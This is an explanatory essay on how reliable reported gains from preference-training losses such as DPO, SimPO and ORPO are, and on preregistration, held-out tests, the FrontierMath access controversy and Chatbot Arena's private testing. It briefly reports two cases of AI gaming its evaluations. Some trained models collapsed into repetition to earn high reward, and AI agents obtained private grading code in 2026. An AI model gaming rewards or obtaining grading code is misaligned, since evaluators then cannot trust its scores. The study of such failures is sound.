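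SimPO had 24 combinations of its own settings in that search and DPO had 5, which would help SimPO's best run but not its 75th percentile. Ahrabian and colleagues reported that SimPO beat their own length-normalized version of DPO on most measures, which makes their praise of SimPO more believable. However, they tried no $\beta$ below 0.01 for DPO, so they didn't search the range where Gorbatovski and colleagues later found DPO's best results on the larger chat models.

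SimPO also uses less memory and slightly less time than DPO because it has no reference model to run. In one set of experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, training took about 330 minutes with SimPO and 360 with DPO.

### ORPO did better with the stage it was meant to save

The ORPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' main comparison differs slightly from the published method, which has no separate SFT stage. The published loss adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer to a term that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers. An answer's odds are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability averaged over its tokens. ASFT's loss has the same structure but treats each answer's odds separately.

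Gorbatovski and colleagues took the two terms apart and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with both terms | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then only ORPO's comparison term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Adding an SFT stage didn't help as long as the SFT term stayed in the loss. The improvement came when the team ran SFT first and then removed that term. ASFT also improved, but only from 14.5% to 16.4%.

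The algebra suggests why the extra term does harm. Putting the log-odds of an answer into $\sigma$ gives back its probability:

$$\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big) = p$$

ASFT's preference term is therefore $-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l)$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The first part, $-\log p_w$, already rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely, as SFT does. ORPO's comparison term also contains $-\log p_w$, plus a correction. Adding the SFT loss again puts more weight on imitating the preferred answer and less on the difference between the two answers.

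The team also gave ORPO and ASFT a scaling parameter $\beta$, which multiplies the log-odds before they go into $\sigma$ and is fixed at 1 in the published versions. With a small $\beta$, the loss keeps pushing the two answers apart even when the preferred one is already well ahead. With a large $\beta$, this push weakens sooner. Tuning $\beta$ on Llama 3.1 8B added 3.5 points to ORPO's length-controlled win rate and 8.3 to ASFT's. On the Reddit summaries, it added 43 points to ASFT's win rate.

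One could call these changes fair, since DPO had both the separate SFT stage and a tunable $\beta$ from the beginning. One could equally say that the team tested an improved method under ORPO's name. ORPO as published scored 14.8% against DPO's 23.4%, which is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to use it in that form. With the changes it scored 24.1%, so odds seem about as good a basis for training as DPO's log-ratios.

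### Why pairwise methods did better

At 8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on both benchmarks. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers have scores of $r_w = 3$ and $r_l = 2$ for one prompt, and 0.5 and −0.5 for another. The preferred answer leads by 1 in both cases, so a pairwise loss such as $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ is 0.313 for both. ASFT's pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$, is 2.18 for the first prompt and 0.95 for the second. Nearly all of the 2.18 comes from the rejected answer's score of 2. The loss pushes that score down hard and the preferred answer's score up only slightly, so it tends to lower the prompt's average score even though the answers are already in the right order.

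Gorbatovski and colleagues think this wastes some of the model's capacity. The difference should show up mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on very easy tasks and neither kind of method does well on very hard ones. They simulated this with tiny neural networks, averaging over 1,000 runs. When some prompts had higher scores than others, pairwise and pointwise losses did about equally well with one hidden unit, pairwise losses did better with three, and the gap closed again with more than four.

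The explanation fits the results, but the team designed the simulation to test an idea it formed after seeing them. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, and on Llama 3.1 8B the pairwise-pointwise split had the largest gap in favour of one group, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. Researchers who look at enough possible splits will find one like that by chance, but the team had already described this split in February 2025, before it added the Mistral results. Mistral showed the same complete separation, as did the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on average maths scores.

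The split was much weaker on the 3B Llama model and disappeared on the Reddit task. Seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons on the Reddit task, so it was too easy to reveal differences between them.

### Twenty variants on school maths

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on a narrower task. Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on answers it had generated itself to the training problems of GSM8K, then tested it on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Each method got five training runs with different random seeds. Some of the results:

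| Method | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between runs | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

Li corrected for the 19 comparisons with the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by 19 to give 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO by this standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

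The experiment is too small to support Li's conclusion that changing the loss brings negligible gains. A variant whose runs vary as much as DPO's would have to lead by about 6 points to pass the threshold. Li states that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which can't be right with this much variation. Without the correction, the 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from roughly 1 to 7 points. To show that two methods are equivalent, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and then find an interval that stays within it, and these intervals are far too wide.

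A smaller part of the study suggests the opposite. After fixing a software fault that had kept the training data in the same order for every seed, Li retrained five methods three times each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and IPO's worst run beat DPO's best by 2.4 points. The fault also casts some doubt on the main experiment, because Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with exactly the same loss on all five seeds.

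### SimPO with the wrong settings

Li ran SimPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. With Li's values, the preferred answer reaches the target margin only if its average log-probability is higher by 0.5/0.1 = 5, which makes each of its tokens about 150 times as likely as the other answer's. A working language model could hardly reach that target. With the recommended values, a lead of 0.2 to 0.75 is enough. The 11.5-point deficit therefore shows that SimPO can do badly with a $\beta$ copied from DPO, but it is very little evidence about SimPO with sensible settings.

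Even so, SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$. GSM8K scores depend on how strictly the scoring program reads an answer. The strict rule accepts only answers in the required format, while the flexible one also looks for a number elsewhere in the text:

| Method | 1.5B, strict (%) | 7B, strict (%) | 7B, flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
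| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Li presents SimPO's rise from last to first as a complete reversal of the ranking, but under the flexible rule SimPO ranks fourth of five at 7B and DPO ranks first. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal. Under the strict rule, SimPO also leads DPO by only 2 points, or about 1.4 standard errors by the simple formula, and the 7B runs had no working variation between seeds.

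The differences between methods hardly carried over to other tests. At 1.5B, the scores of Li's five main methods (SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and an online method) spanned 19 points on GSM8K but only half a point on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. SimPO came second on MATH. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model's average was within 0.3 points of the original model's.

Rankings also change between starting models of about the same size. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) rated six methods on eight kinds of tasks. SimPO had the lowest average of the six on SmolLM-3B (4.59, with DPO at 4.70) and the highest on Llama-3.2-3B (6.62, with DPO at 6.45). On SmolLM, only PPO improved on the untrained model. ORPO averaged 2.12 on Llama, compared with 6.33 for the untrained model, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair result for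 the method.

### A larger search with a weak judge

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tested 17 algorithms, not including SimPO or ORPO, in more than 3,500 training runs on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They tried three values of each of three settings for every method. They asked the methods' developers which settings to search, which is a good answer to the complaint that outsiders don't know how to tune a method.

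A larger Gemma model then compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are the win rates for DPO, five later methods that also learn directly from preferences or ratings, and three reinforcement learning methods:

| Method | Reddit summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| DRO | 61 | 58 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
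| EXO | 51 | 48 |
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

None of the five later methods beat DPO on either task, and only IPO tied with it, on summaries. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so DPO's 5-point lead over GPO on summaries could be chance, but its 18-point lead over IPO on dialogue almost certainly isn't. Spangher also co-wrote the paper that introduced DRO, which finished in the middle, so the team is unlikely to have published this table to promote its own work.

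DPO may have had an advantage, though. Spangher and colleagues ran it online, collecting new preferences on the model's current answers during training, whereas the original DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs. If the other preference methods used fixed pairs, part of DPO's lead comes from fresher data.

The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random and equally common on all pairs, even a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO won 75% on summaries, so the judge must have been more accurate on those pairs or systematically biased towards some feature of GRPO's summaries. Random errors would pull all win rates towards 50% and hide real differences, while a systematic bias could create false ones. The study can't separate the two. The team also warns that some models earned high rewards by collapsing into repetition,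 including one that answered a post about a relationship by repeating the fragment "increa".

### What makes a bigger difference than the loss

The training data can matter more than the choice between SimPO and DPO. In the *AlphaPO* experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO led DPO by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. When a stronger reward model chose the preferred answers in the training pairs, SimPO's score rose from 42.1% to 51.7%. A paper that trained SimPO on the better pairs and DPO on the weaker ones could report a gain of more than 12 points and credit it all to the new loss.

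The SFT stage matters too, but it doesn't need much data. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that increasing the SFT data from 3% to 5% of UltraChat more than doubled the final length-controlled win rate. With 10%, or about 21,000 conversations, all methods reached at least 95% of their full-data performance.

Larger models also gain more from preference optimization. DPO raised the SFT model's length-controlled win rate by 6 points for the 3B Llama model and by 17 for the 8B one. Li's estimates exaggerate the contrast between the effect of scale, about 50 points on GSM8K, and that of the loss, about 1 point. The smallest and largest Qwen models differed by 56 points before any training, so the 50 points are weak evidence about training. The 1-point estimate for the loss is also hard to reconcile with Li's corrected runs, in which IPO led DPO by 3.

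The evidence for online training is mixed. Li tested a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each problem and rewards those that beat the group's average. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0% on GSM8K, 9 points more than DPO and 4 more than SFT. At 0.5 billion, it did slightly worse than DPO and used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods. On MATH, its advantage disappeared. In Spangher and colleagues' study, where DPO was also online, GRPO led DPO by 6 points on summaries and trailed it by 1 on dialogue, but neither difference is statistically significant.

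## Would preregistration make these claims more reliable?

Even Gorbatovski and colleagues chose each method's best setting using the same AlpacaEval 2 score that they then reported. Researchers who preregister a study settle such choices before they run the experiment, by recording their hypotheses, design and analysis in a time-stamped plan. They make the plan public immediately or later, so readers can compare it with the paper and see what changed.

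### A dated plan or a reviewed one

In the simpler form of preregistration, a researcher fills in a questionnaire on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which records the date. Nobody reviews the plan. The researcher can keep it private until the study is finished and can depart from it, as long as the paper lists and explains the changes. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) that a team could simply commit its plan to the project's code repository. An outside host would be safer, because a team can alter the dates in its own repository.

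A registered report adds peer review before the results exist. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes two stages. Authors first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If the reviewers are satisfied, often after revisions, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. The authors then do the research and submit the full paper. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but they may not reopen the debate about the methods. Authors can add unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

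The two forms protect against different kinds of inflation:

| Source of inflation | Dated plan | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the metric or data sets after seeing results | Readers can spot it | Reviewers check for it |
| Adding prompts until a lead appears | Readers can spot it | Reviewers check for it |
| Leaving a disappointing study unpublished | Little protection | Strong protection |
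| Tuning the baseline too little | Readers can see the planned budget | Reviewers can ask for more tuning |
| Reporting the luckiest of ten variants | Helps if the plan includes a fresh test | Reviewers can ask for a fresh test |
| Building the test and the method from one idea | No protection | Helps only if reviewers notice |

In the earlier example with five metrics, committing to one of them beforehand cuts the chance of a false win from 23% to 5%. But preregistration does little about the ten teams that try the same useless idea and publish only the two successes. With registered reports, journals would accept all ten papers before anyone knew the results.

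Neither form fixes a poor test. A team could register the flattery benchmark that rewards a stubborn model, follow its plan exactly and report a misleading score. Hofman and colleagues give an example from their own field, predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Registering the first metric would stop a team from switching to it later, but the score would still overstate how well the model predicts sharing.

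### Heart trials before and after 2000

Medicine adopted registration first. A 1997 US law led to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. By 2005, a committee of leading medical editors required registration before publication.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded all of them, at more than half a million dollars a year each. They recalculated the effect on each trial's main outcome:

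| | Published before 2000, not registered beforehand | Published from 2000 on, registered beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the investigators could have picked their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) as successes, about the same share as before 2000.

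This is good evidence that the freedom to switch outcomes *could* produce such a gap, but it doesn't prove registration caused the drop. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so Kaplan and Irvin couldn't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

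Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments didn't face tougher comparisons. Companies helped fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely, if anything. Publication bias is also an unlikely explanation, since nearly all trials of this size get published.

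The trials' main outcomes also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials mainly measured something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measures are often easier to change than the number of deaths. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or other medical events, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and only 1 of 21 did afterwards, so the change in outcomes can't explain the whole drop.

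### What happened in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports. The 95% confidence interval for the registered reports is about 32% to 56%, so chance can't account for the gap.

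Other differences between registered reports and standard papers might explain why registered reports contain more negative results. Chambers and Tzavella point out that researchers guaranteed publication may test riskier hypotheses, which are more often wrong. Registered reports may also attract careful researchers who would have reported their failures anyway. To separate these explanations, Chambers and Tzavella suggest comparing how plausible the hypotheses were and comparing both kinds of paper by the same researchers.

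The evidence for dated plans without review is weaker. One comparison matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar non-preregistered studies from the same years. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, against 68% in the others. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference wasn't significant. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116.

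That comparison also has problems. The researchers counted results differently in the two groups, because only the preregistered studies had a list of hypotheses to check. All 386 studies were published, so journals could have rejected preregistered studies with disappointing results. Earlier comparisons did find fewer positive results among preregistered studies, but they included registered reports. Review and guaranteed publication probably reduce positive results more than the time stamp does, although none of these comparisons assigned researchers to one format or the other.

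### Attempts in machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers there accepted papers before the experiments were run, so Hofman and colleagues class them as registered reports. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) mentions an earlier workshop at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that the NeurIPS workshops drew few submissions compared with the main conference, and that AI venues still didn't require preregistration.

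In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched their field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a plan. They then drafted questions for researchers to answer in advance about the data, the parameter settings and how they would measure the quality of a model's output. Some of the questions cover error analysis, such as which errors the researchers expect and how they will choose the examples to inspect. Answering these in advance would make it harder to publish only the examples where a new method does well.

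Hofman and colleagues proposed a two-part plan. Before training, researchers write down the question, the data, the metric and the baselines. They can then train and adjust their models freely. Before they open the test set, they record the final model, how they trained it, whether they have already seen the test data and any changes to the first part. This suits machine learning better than a single plan, because nobody has to predict which model will work best.

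Six PhD students tried the procedure in 90-minute sessions, using survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to one approach, and Hofman and colleagues think these students would otherwise have tried two versions of the task and kept the one that looked better. One student came to prefer another way of filling in missing answers but stuck to the plan. Three of the six said that after a disappointing test score they would go back to the test data in ways that could bias the result, so the form evidently hadn't taught them why a test set should be used only once. With six volunteers and no comparison group, the study can't show how much bias the procedure prevents.

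The newest proposal, Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), covers experiments on how AI agents behave. It asks researchers to register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the judge model with its instructions, and a rule for handling refusals. It also asks them to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. If they plan to test several models or prompts, they must list them all beforehand and report every result.

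Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. People typically score 0.3 to 0.6 on the anchoring index. The models' scores ranged from below zero, which means the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. The range probably exaggerates the problem, because each version used a single question and most real studies would average over several.

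Vaccaro's template is for studies of model behaviour, such as how often a model flatters its users, and doesn't cover comparisons of training methods. None of these proposals measures whether registration makes reported gains in machine learning more accurate. In alignment research, Navaie's unfinished follow-up study is preregistered, but it examines how researchers verify their claims, not whether a training method works. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had to describe each method before they saw its score, which comes close to writing a dated plan for a single run.

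### Would it slow down discovery?

Søgaard and colleagues present the debate as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The sceptic cites a study of how a language model transfers what it learns in one language to others. The researchers found that transfer worked best between languages with similar structures, which they could hardly have included in a preregistration plan. The supporter replies that such exploratory work needn't be preregistered, as long as researchers say it is exploratory. They can then preregister a second study to confirm what they found.

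The sceptic's better argument is that if preregistered papers seem more trustworthy and get accepted more easily, supervisors will steer students towards safe, predictable questions. The supporter would welcome more confirmatory research, but that doesn't answer the worry. Chambers and Tzavella describe an experiment that offers some reassurance, in which 353 scientists rated registered reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers and about equally novel and creative.

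A more practical concern is that a model may be out of date by the time reviewers approve a plan to test it. A date-stamped plan avoids this delay because it needs no reviewers. Researchers can also include rules for foreseeable changes. Vaccaro gives the example of switching to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%. A team could likewise commit to testing the newest version of a model available on a certain day.

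Journals can also use results-blind review, where the authors have finished the study but the reviewers see only the question and methods. At least 13 journals offered this when Chambers and Tzavella wrote. It stops reviewers from favouring positive results, but it comes too late to stop authors from choosing a flattering metric. Van Miltenburg and colleagues see the slower pace of registered reports as partly an advantage, since a team promised publication no longer has to race its rivals.

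### Can't a team run the experiment first?

If an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, a researcher can run it a hundred times, preregister the version that worked and run it once more. Horton and colleagues concluded in 2023 that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering such experiments. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because cost limits how many versions of an expensive experiment people try, and cheap experiments need some other limit.

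Disclosing pilot work only partly solves the problem, because a dishonest team can lie about it. But it does help an honest team that would otherwise forget or not think to mention the fourteen prompts it tried before the one it reported. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final experiment, but the code usually doesn't include the versions the team abandoned.

Public benchmarks make the problem worse because a team may have used AlpacaEval 2 for months, and read dozens of papers that report scores on it, before registering anything. The sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue argues that a strict rule to register before collecting data would allow only one preregistered study per data set. The supporter accepts this and says more new test sets would be good. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also recommend confirming a finding on new test data. Without new data, registration stops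 further searching but can't undo the searching a team has already done.

### A specimen plan for a new preference loss

Here is a short plan that a team could register before comparing its new loss with existing ones. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | At equal length, a judge prefers answers from the new loss to those from the best existing one |
| Primary metric | Length-controlled win rate against fixed reference answers on 1,600 new prompts, with the judge's exact version and instructions |
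| Baselines | DPO and SimPO, with the same SFT model and preference pairs. The main comparison is with whichever scores higher on the tuning prompts |
| Tuning | 24 settings per method, within ranges listed in the plan, scored on 500 separate prompts. If a method's best value is at the edge of its range, the team tries four more settings beyond it |
| Seeds | Five new training runs with each method's best setting. All of them count, even if one collapses |
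| Smallest gain of interest | 3 points |
| Success | The 95% interval for the lead is entirely above 0 and reaches at least 3 points |
| Failure | The whole interval is below 3 points |
| Inconclusive | Any other result. The team announces no winner |
| Secondary results | The paper includes scores for knowledge, maths and safety, whatever they are. None can replace the primary metric |
| Earlier work | The number of earlier versions of the loss and training runs, and every benchmark the team has already used |

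Suppose the standard error of the lead is 1 point, counting both the choice of prompts and the variation between training runs. The interval extends about 2 points to each side. A measured lead above 2 points is a success, one below 1 point is a failure, and anything in between is inconclusive. The new loss has about a 2% chance of success if it is no better than the baseline, and about an 84% chance if its true lead is 3 points.

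The plan requires at least 87 training runs, 72 for tuning and 15 for the final comparison. Few teams could afford to do all of these secretly before registering, so the objection about cheap experiments is weaker here than for studies that only prompt a finished model. A team could still rehearse with a smaller model, which is why the plan includes disclosure of earlier work.

Bell and Kampman suggest registering either the range of settings or the procedure for searching it, and the specimen does both. The rule about the edge of the range matters most for the baselines. Meng and colleagues could have registered their three values of $\beta$ for DPO, followed the plan and still reported much the same lead for SimPO on Mistral-Base. A reviewer of a registered report could have asked for a wider search, but probably only if they already suspected that DPO needed one.

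## Do held-out tests run by third parties solve the problem?

A team that preregisters its study still runs its own test. A held-out test uses items that a method's developers could not see or tune on, and it protects better when someone else runs it. Such tests are good at exposing methods that score well because they were tuned on the benchmark. They help less with badly tuned baselines, and the people who run them can have their own interests.

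Researchers use four main designs, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A public test that the team leaves out of tuning | Choosing settings by the final score | Readers have to trust the team, and the training data may contain the questions |
| Separate development and unseen tests, fixed in advance | The same, and the gap between the two shows how far the team overfitted | The team still picks and runs both |
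| A private test run by an outside body | Training on the questions, and quietly dropping bad scores if the body publishes all of them | Questions can leak, sponsors can get special access, and few people check the answers |
| A fresh test written after the method is fixed | Any tuning on the questions | It is fresh only once, and may be harder than the old test |

### One team, two sets of tests

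Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used the second design for *Tülu 3*, a set of open models. They trained Llama models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They used 12 tests during development and held out 7 others, and didn't look at the held-out scores until the models were finished. They also designed the prompts for the held-out tests separately, so that habits from the development tests wouldn't carry over.

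Afterwards they ran earlier versions of the models on both sets to find out which decisions had overfitted. These are some of the results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Change | Skill | Development test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding synthetic "persona" data to SFT | Following precise instructions | 53.6 → 72.8 | 18.0 → 17.6 |
| Adding maths data to SFT | Maths | 23.5 → 31.5 | 23.3 → 32.3 |
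| DPO after SFT | Following precise instructions | 72.8 → 81.1 | 17.6 → 23.9 |
| DPO after SFT | Maths | 31.5 → 42.0 | 32.3 → 33.0 |
| DPO after SFT | Reasoning | 67.9 → 65.8 | 56.2 → 61.8 |

The development test in the first row is IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys 25 kinds of constraint, such as using a certain keyword. The unseen test works the same way with 52 other constraints. The persona data added 19 points on IFEval and nothing on the unseen test, so the model had learned IFEval's constraints rather than the general skill. The maths data helped as much on the unseen test as on its development test.

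DPO's gain in maths fell from 10.5 points on the development test to 0.7 on the unseen test. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a gain of 8.6 points became a loss of 0.3. Lambert and colleagues saw a similar gap when they varied the amount of preference data, and they suspect formatting is the cause. The models had learned to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, which suits the development test. On the unseen test, it interfered with their working and caused the scoring program to misread answers. Some of the missing gain may therefore be real maths ability that the unseen test did not measure.

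On reasoning, by contrast, DPO lowered the development score but added 5.6 points on the unseen test. A team that looked only at the development score might have dropped DPO because it seemed to harm the model.

Lambert and colleagues had no unseen safety test, which limits what the split can show about alignment. The 8B model's average on six safety benchmarks fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end of training. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the SFT model was that safe or had partly learned the benchmarks. Comparisons with rival models are also uncertain, since most of the unseen tests are public and other developers may have used them.

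### A fresh test for a finished model

Eight months later, researchers at the same institute, the Allen Institute for AI, published a harder test of precise instruction following. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench, with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. One constraint asks for two statements to every question. The finished Tülu 3 model couldn't have been tuned on any of this:

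| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Final model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| After DPO and new targeted training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, but overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 82.4 to 28.9. They also chose constraints that models often fail, so a model with no exposure to IFEval would probably score lower on IFBench too. Gains are easier to interpret than absolute scores, and the persona data is strong evidence of overfitting because the same change helped on one test and not on the other.

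The last row shows the model trained with the team's own remedy, reinforcement learning on a wider range of constraints. It scored 11 points higher on IFEval and 19 points higher on IFBench than the DPO model it started from, so this improvement did carry over to IFBench. It also scored 12 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, a drop that a paper reporting only instruction following could have left out.

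IFBench is a less fresh test for this model than for others, because the same team wrote the 29 new training constraints and the 58 test constraints. The two sets don't overlap, but the team designed the training constraints to teach skills that IFBench tests, such as counting and copying. The gain might have been smaller if outsiders had written the test constraints.

A test made of unsolved problems has no answer key that could leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours, so nobody can pick the best of several runs. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%).

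Even this test becomes less useful over time. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the problems have since been solved, and later models may have the solutions in their training data. At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI had not tested any model recent enough to have been trained on them. Alignment researchers can't copy the design directly, because no proof checker can verify that an answer is honest. They would still need a judge or an answer key that somebody wrote.

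### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI's earlier benchmark, FrontierMath, shows how a private test can go wrong. Epoch announced this set of hard, unpublished maths problems in November 2024. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, later complained that contributors hadn't known who was paying. It also said most people had assumed that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test.

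Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed much of the complaint. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and didn't get it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch was free to test any model and publish the results. It conceded that it should have told contributors more.

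As a safeguard, Epoch was preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. This stops a company from training on Epoch's solutions, but the company could still have its own mathematicians solve the problems. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so.

OpenAI's scores were much higher than Epoch's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch's own run gave 11%. For o3, OpenAI had announced more than 25%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* says that figure was probably an upper bound, achieved by a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI released. Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the released o3 came third in Epoch's tests, behind another OpenAI model that scored 15% to 19%.

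These gaps raise the suspicion of cheating only because OpenAI had access to the answers, and they are poor evidence of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three other possible reasons for them. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, let it compute for longer, or tested it on a different set of problems (180, where Epoch used 290). Any of these could change the score a lot.

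Secrecy also made FrontierMath's errors harder to find, because only the few people allowed to read a private benchmark can report its mistakes, rather than the thousands of researchers who work with a public one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

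Keeping a test secret can also simply fail, as it did in 2026 when AI agents obtained private grading code.

### Private tries at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena looks hard to overfit, because visitors write new prompts every day and vote without knowing which models they are comparing. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers could test many versions in private and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10, and the researchers found no private versions from academic labs.

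To see how much extra submissions can help, they submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The site's operator, then called LMArena, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that can submit several versions and keep the highest score benefits from that noise.

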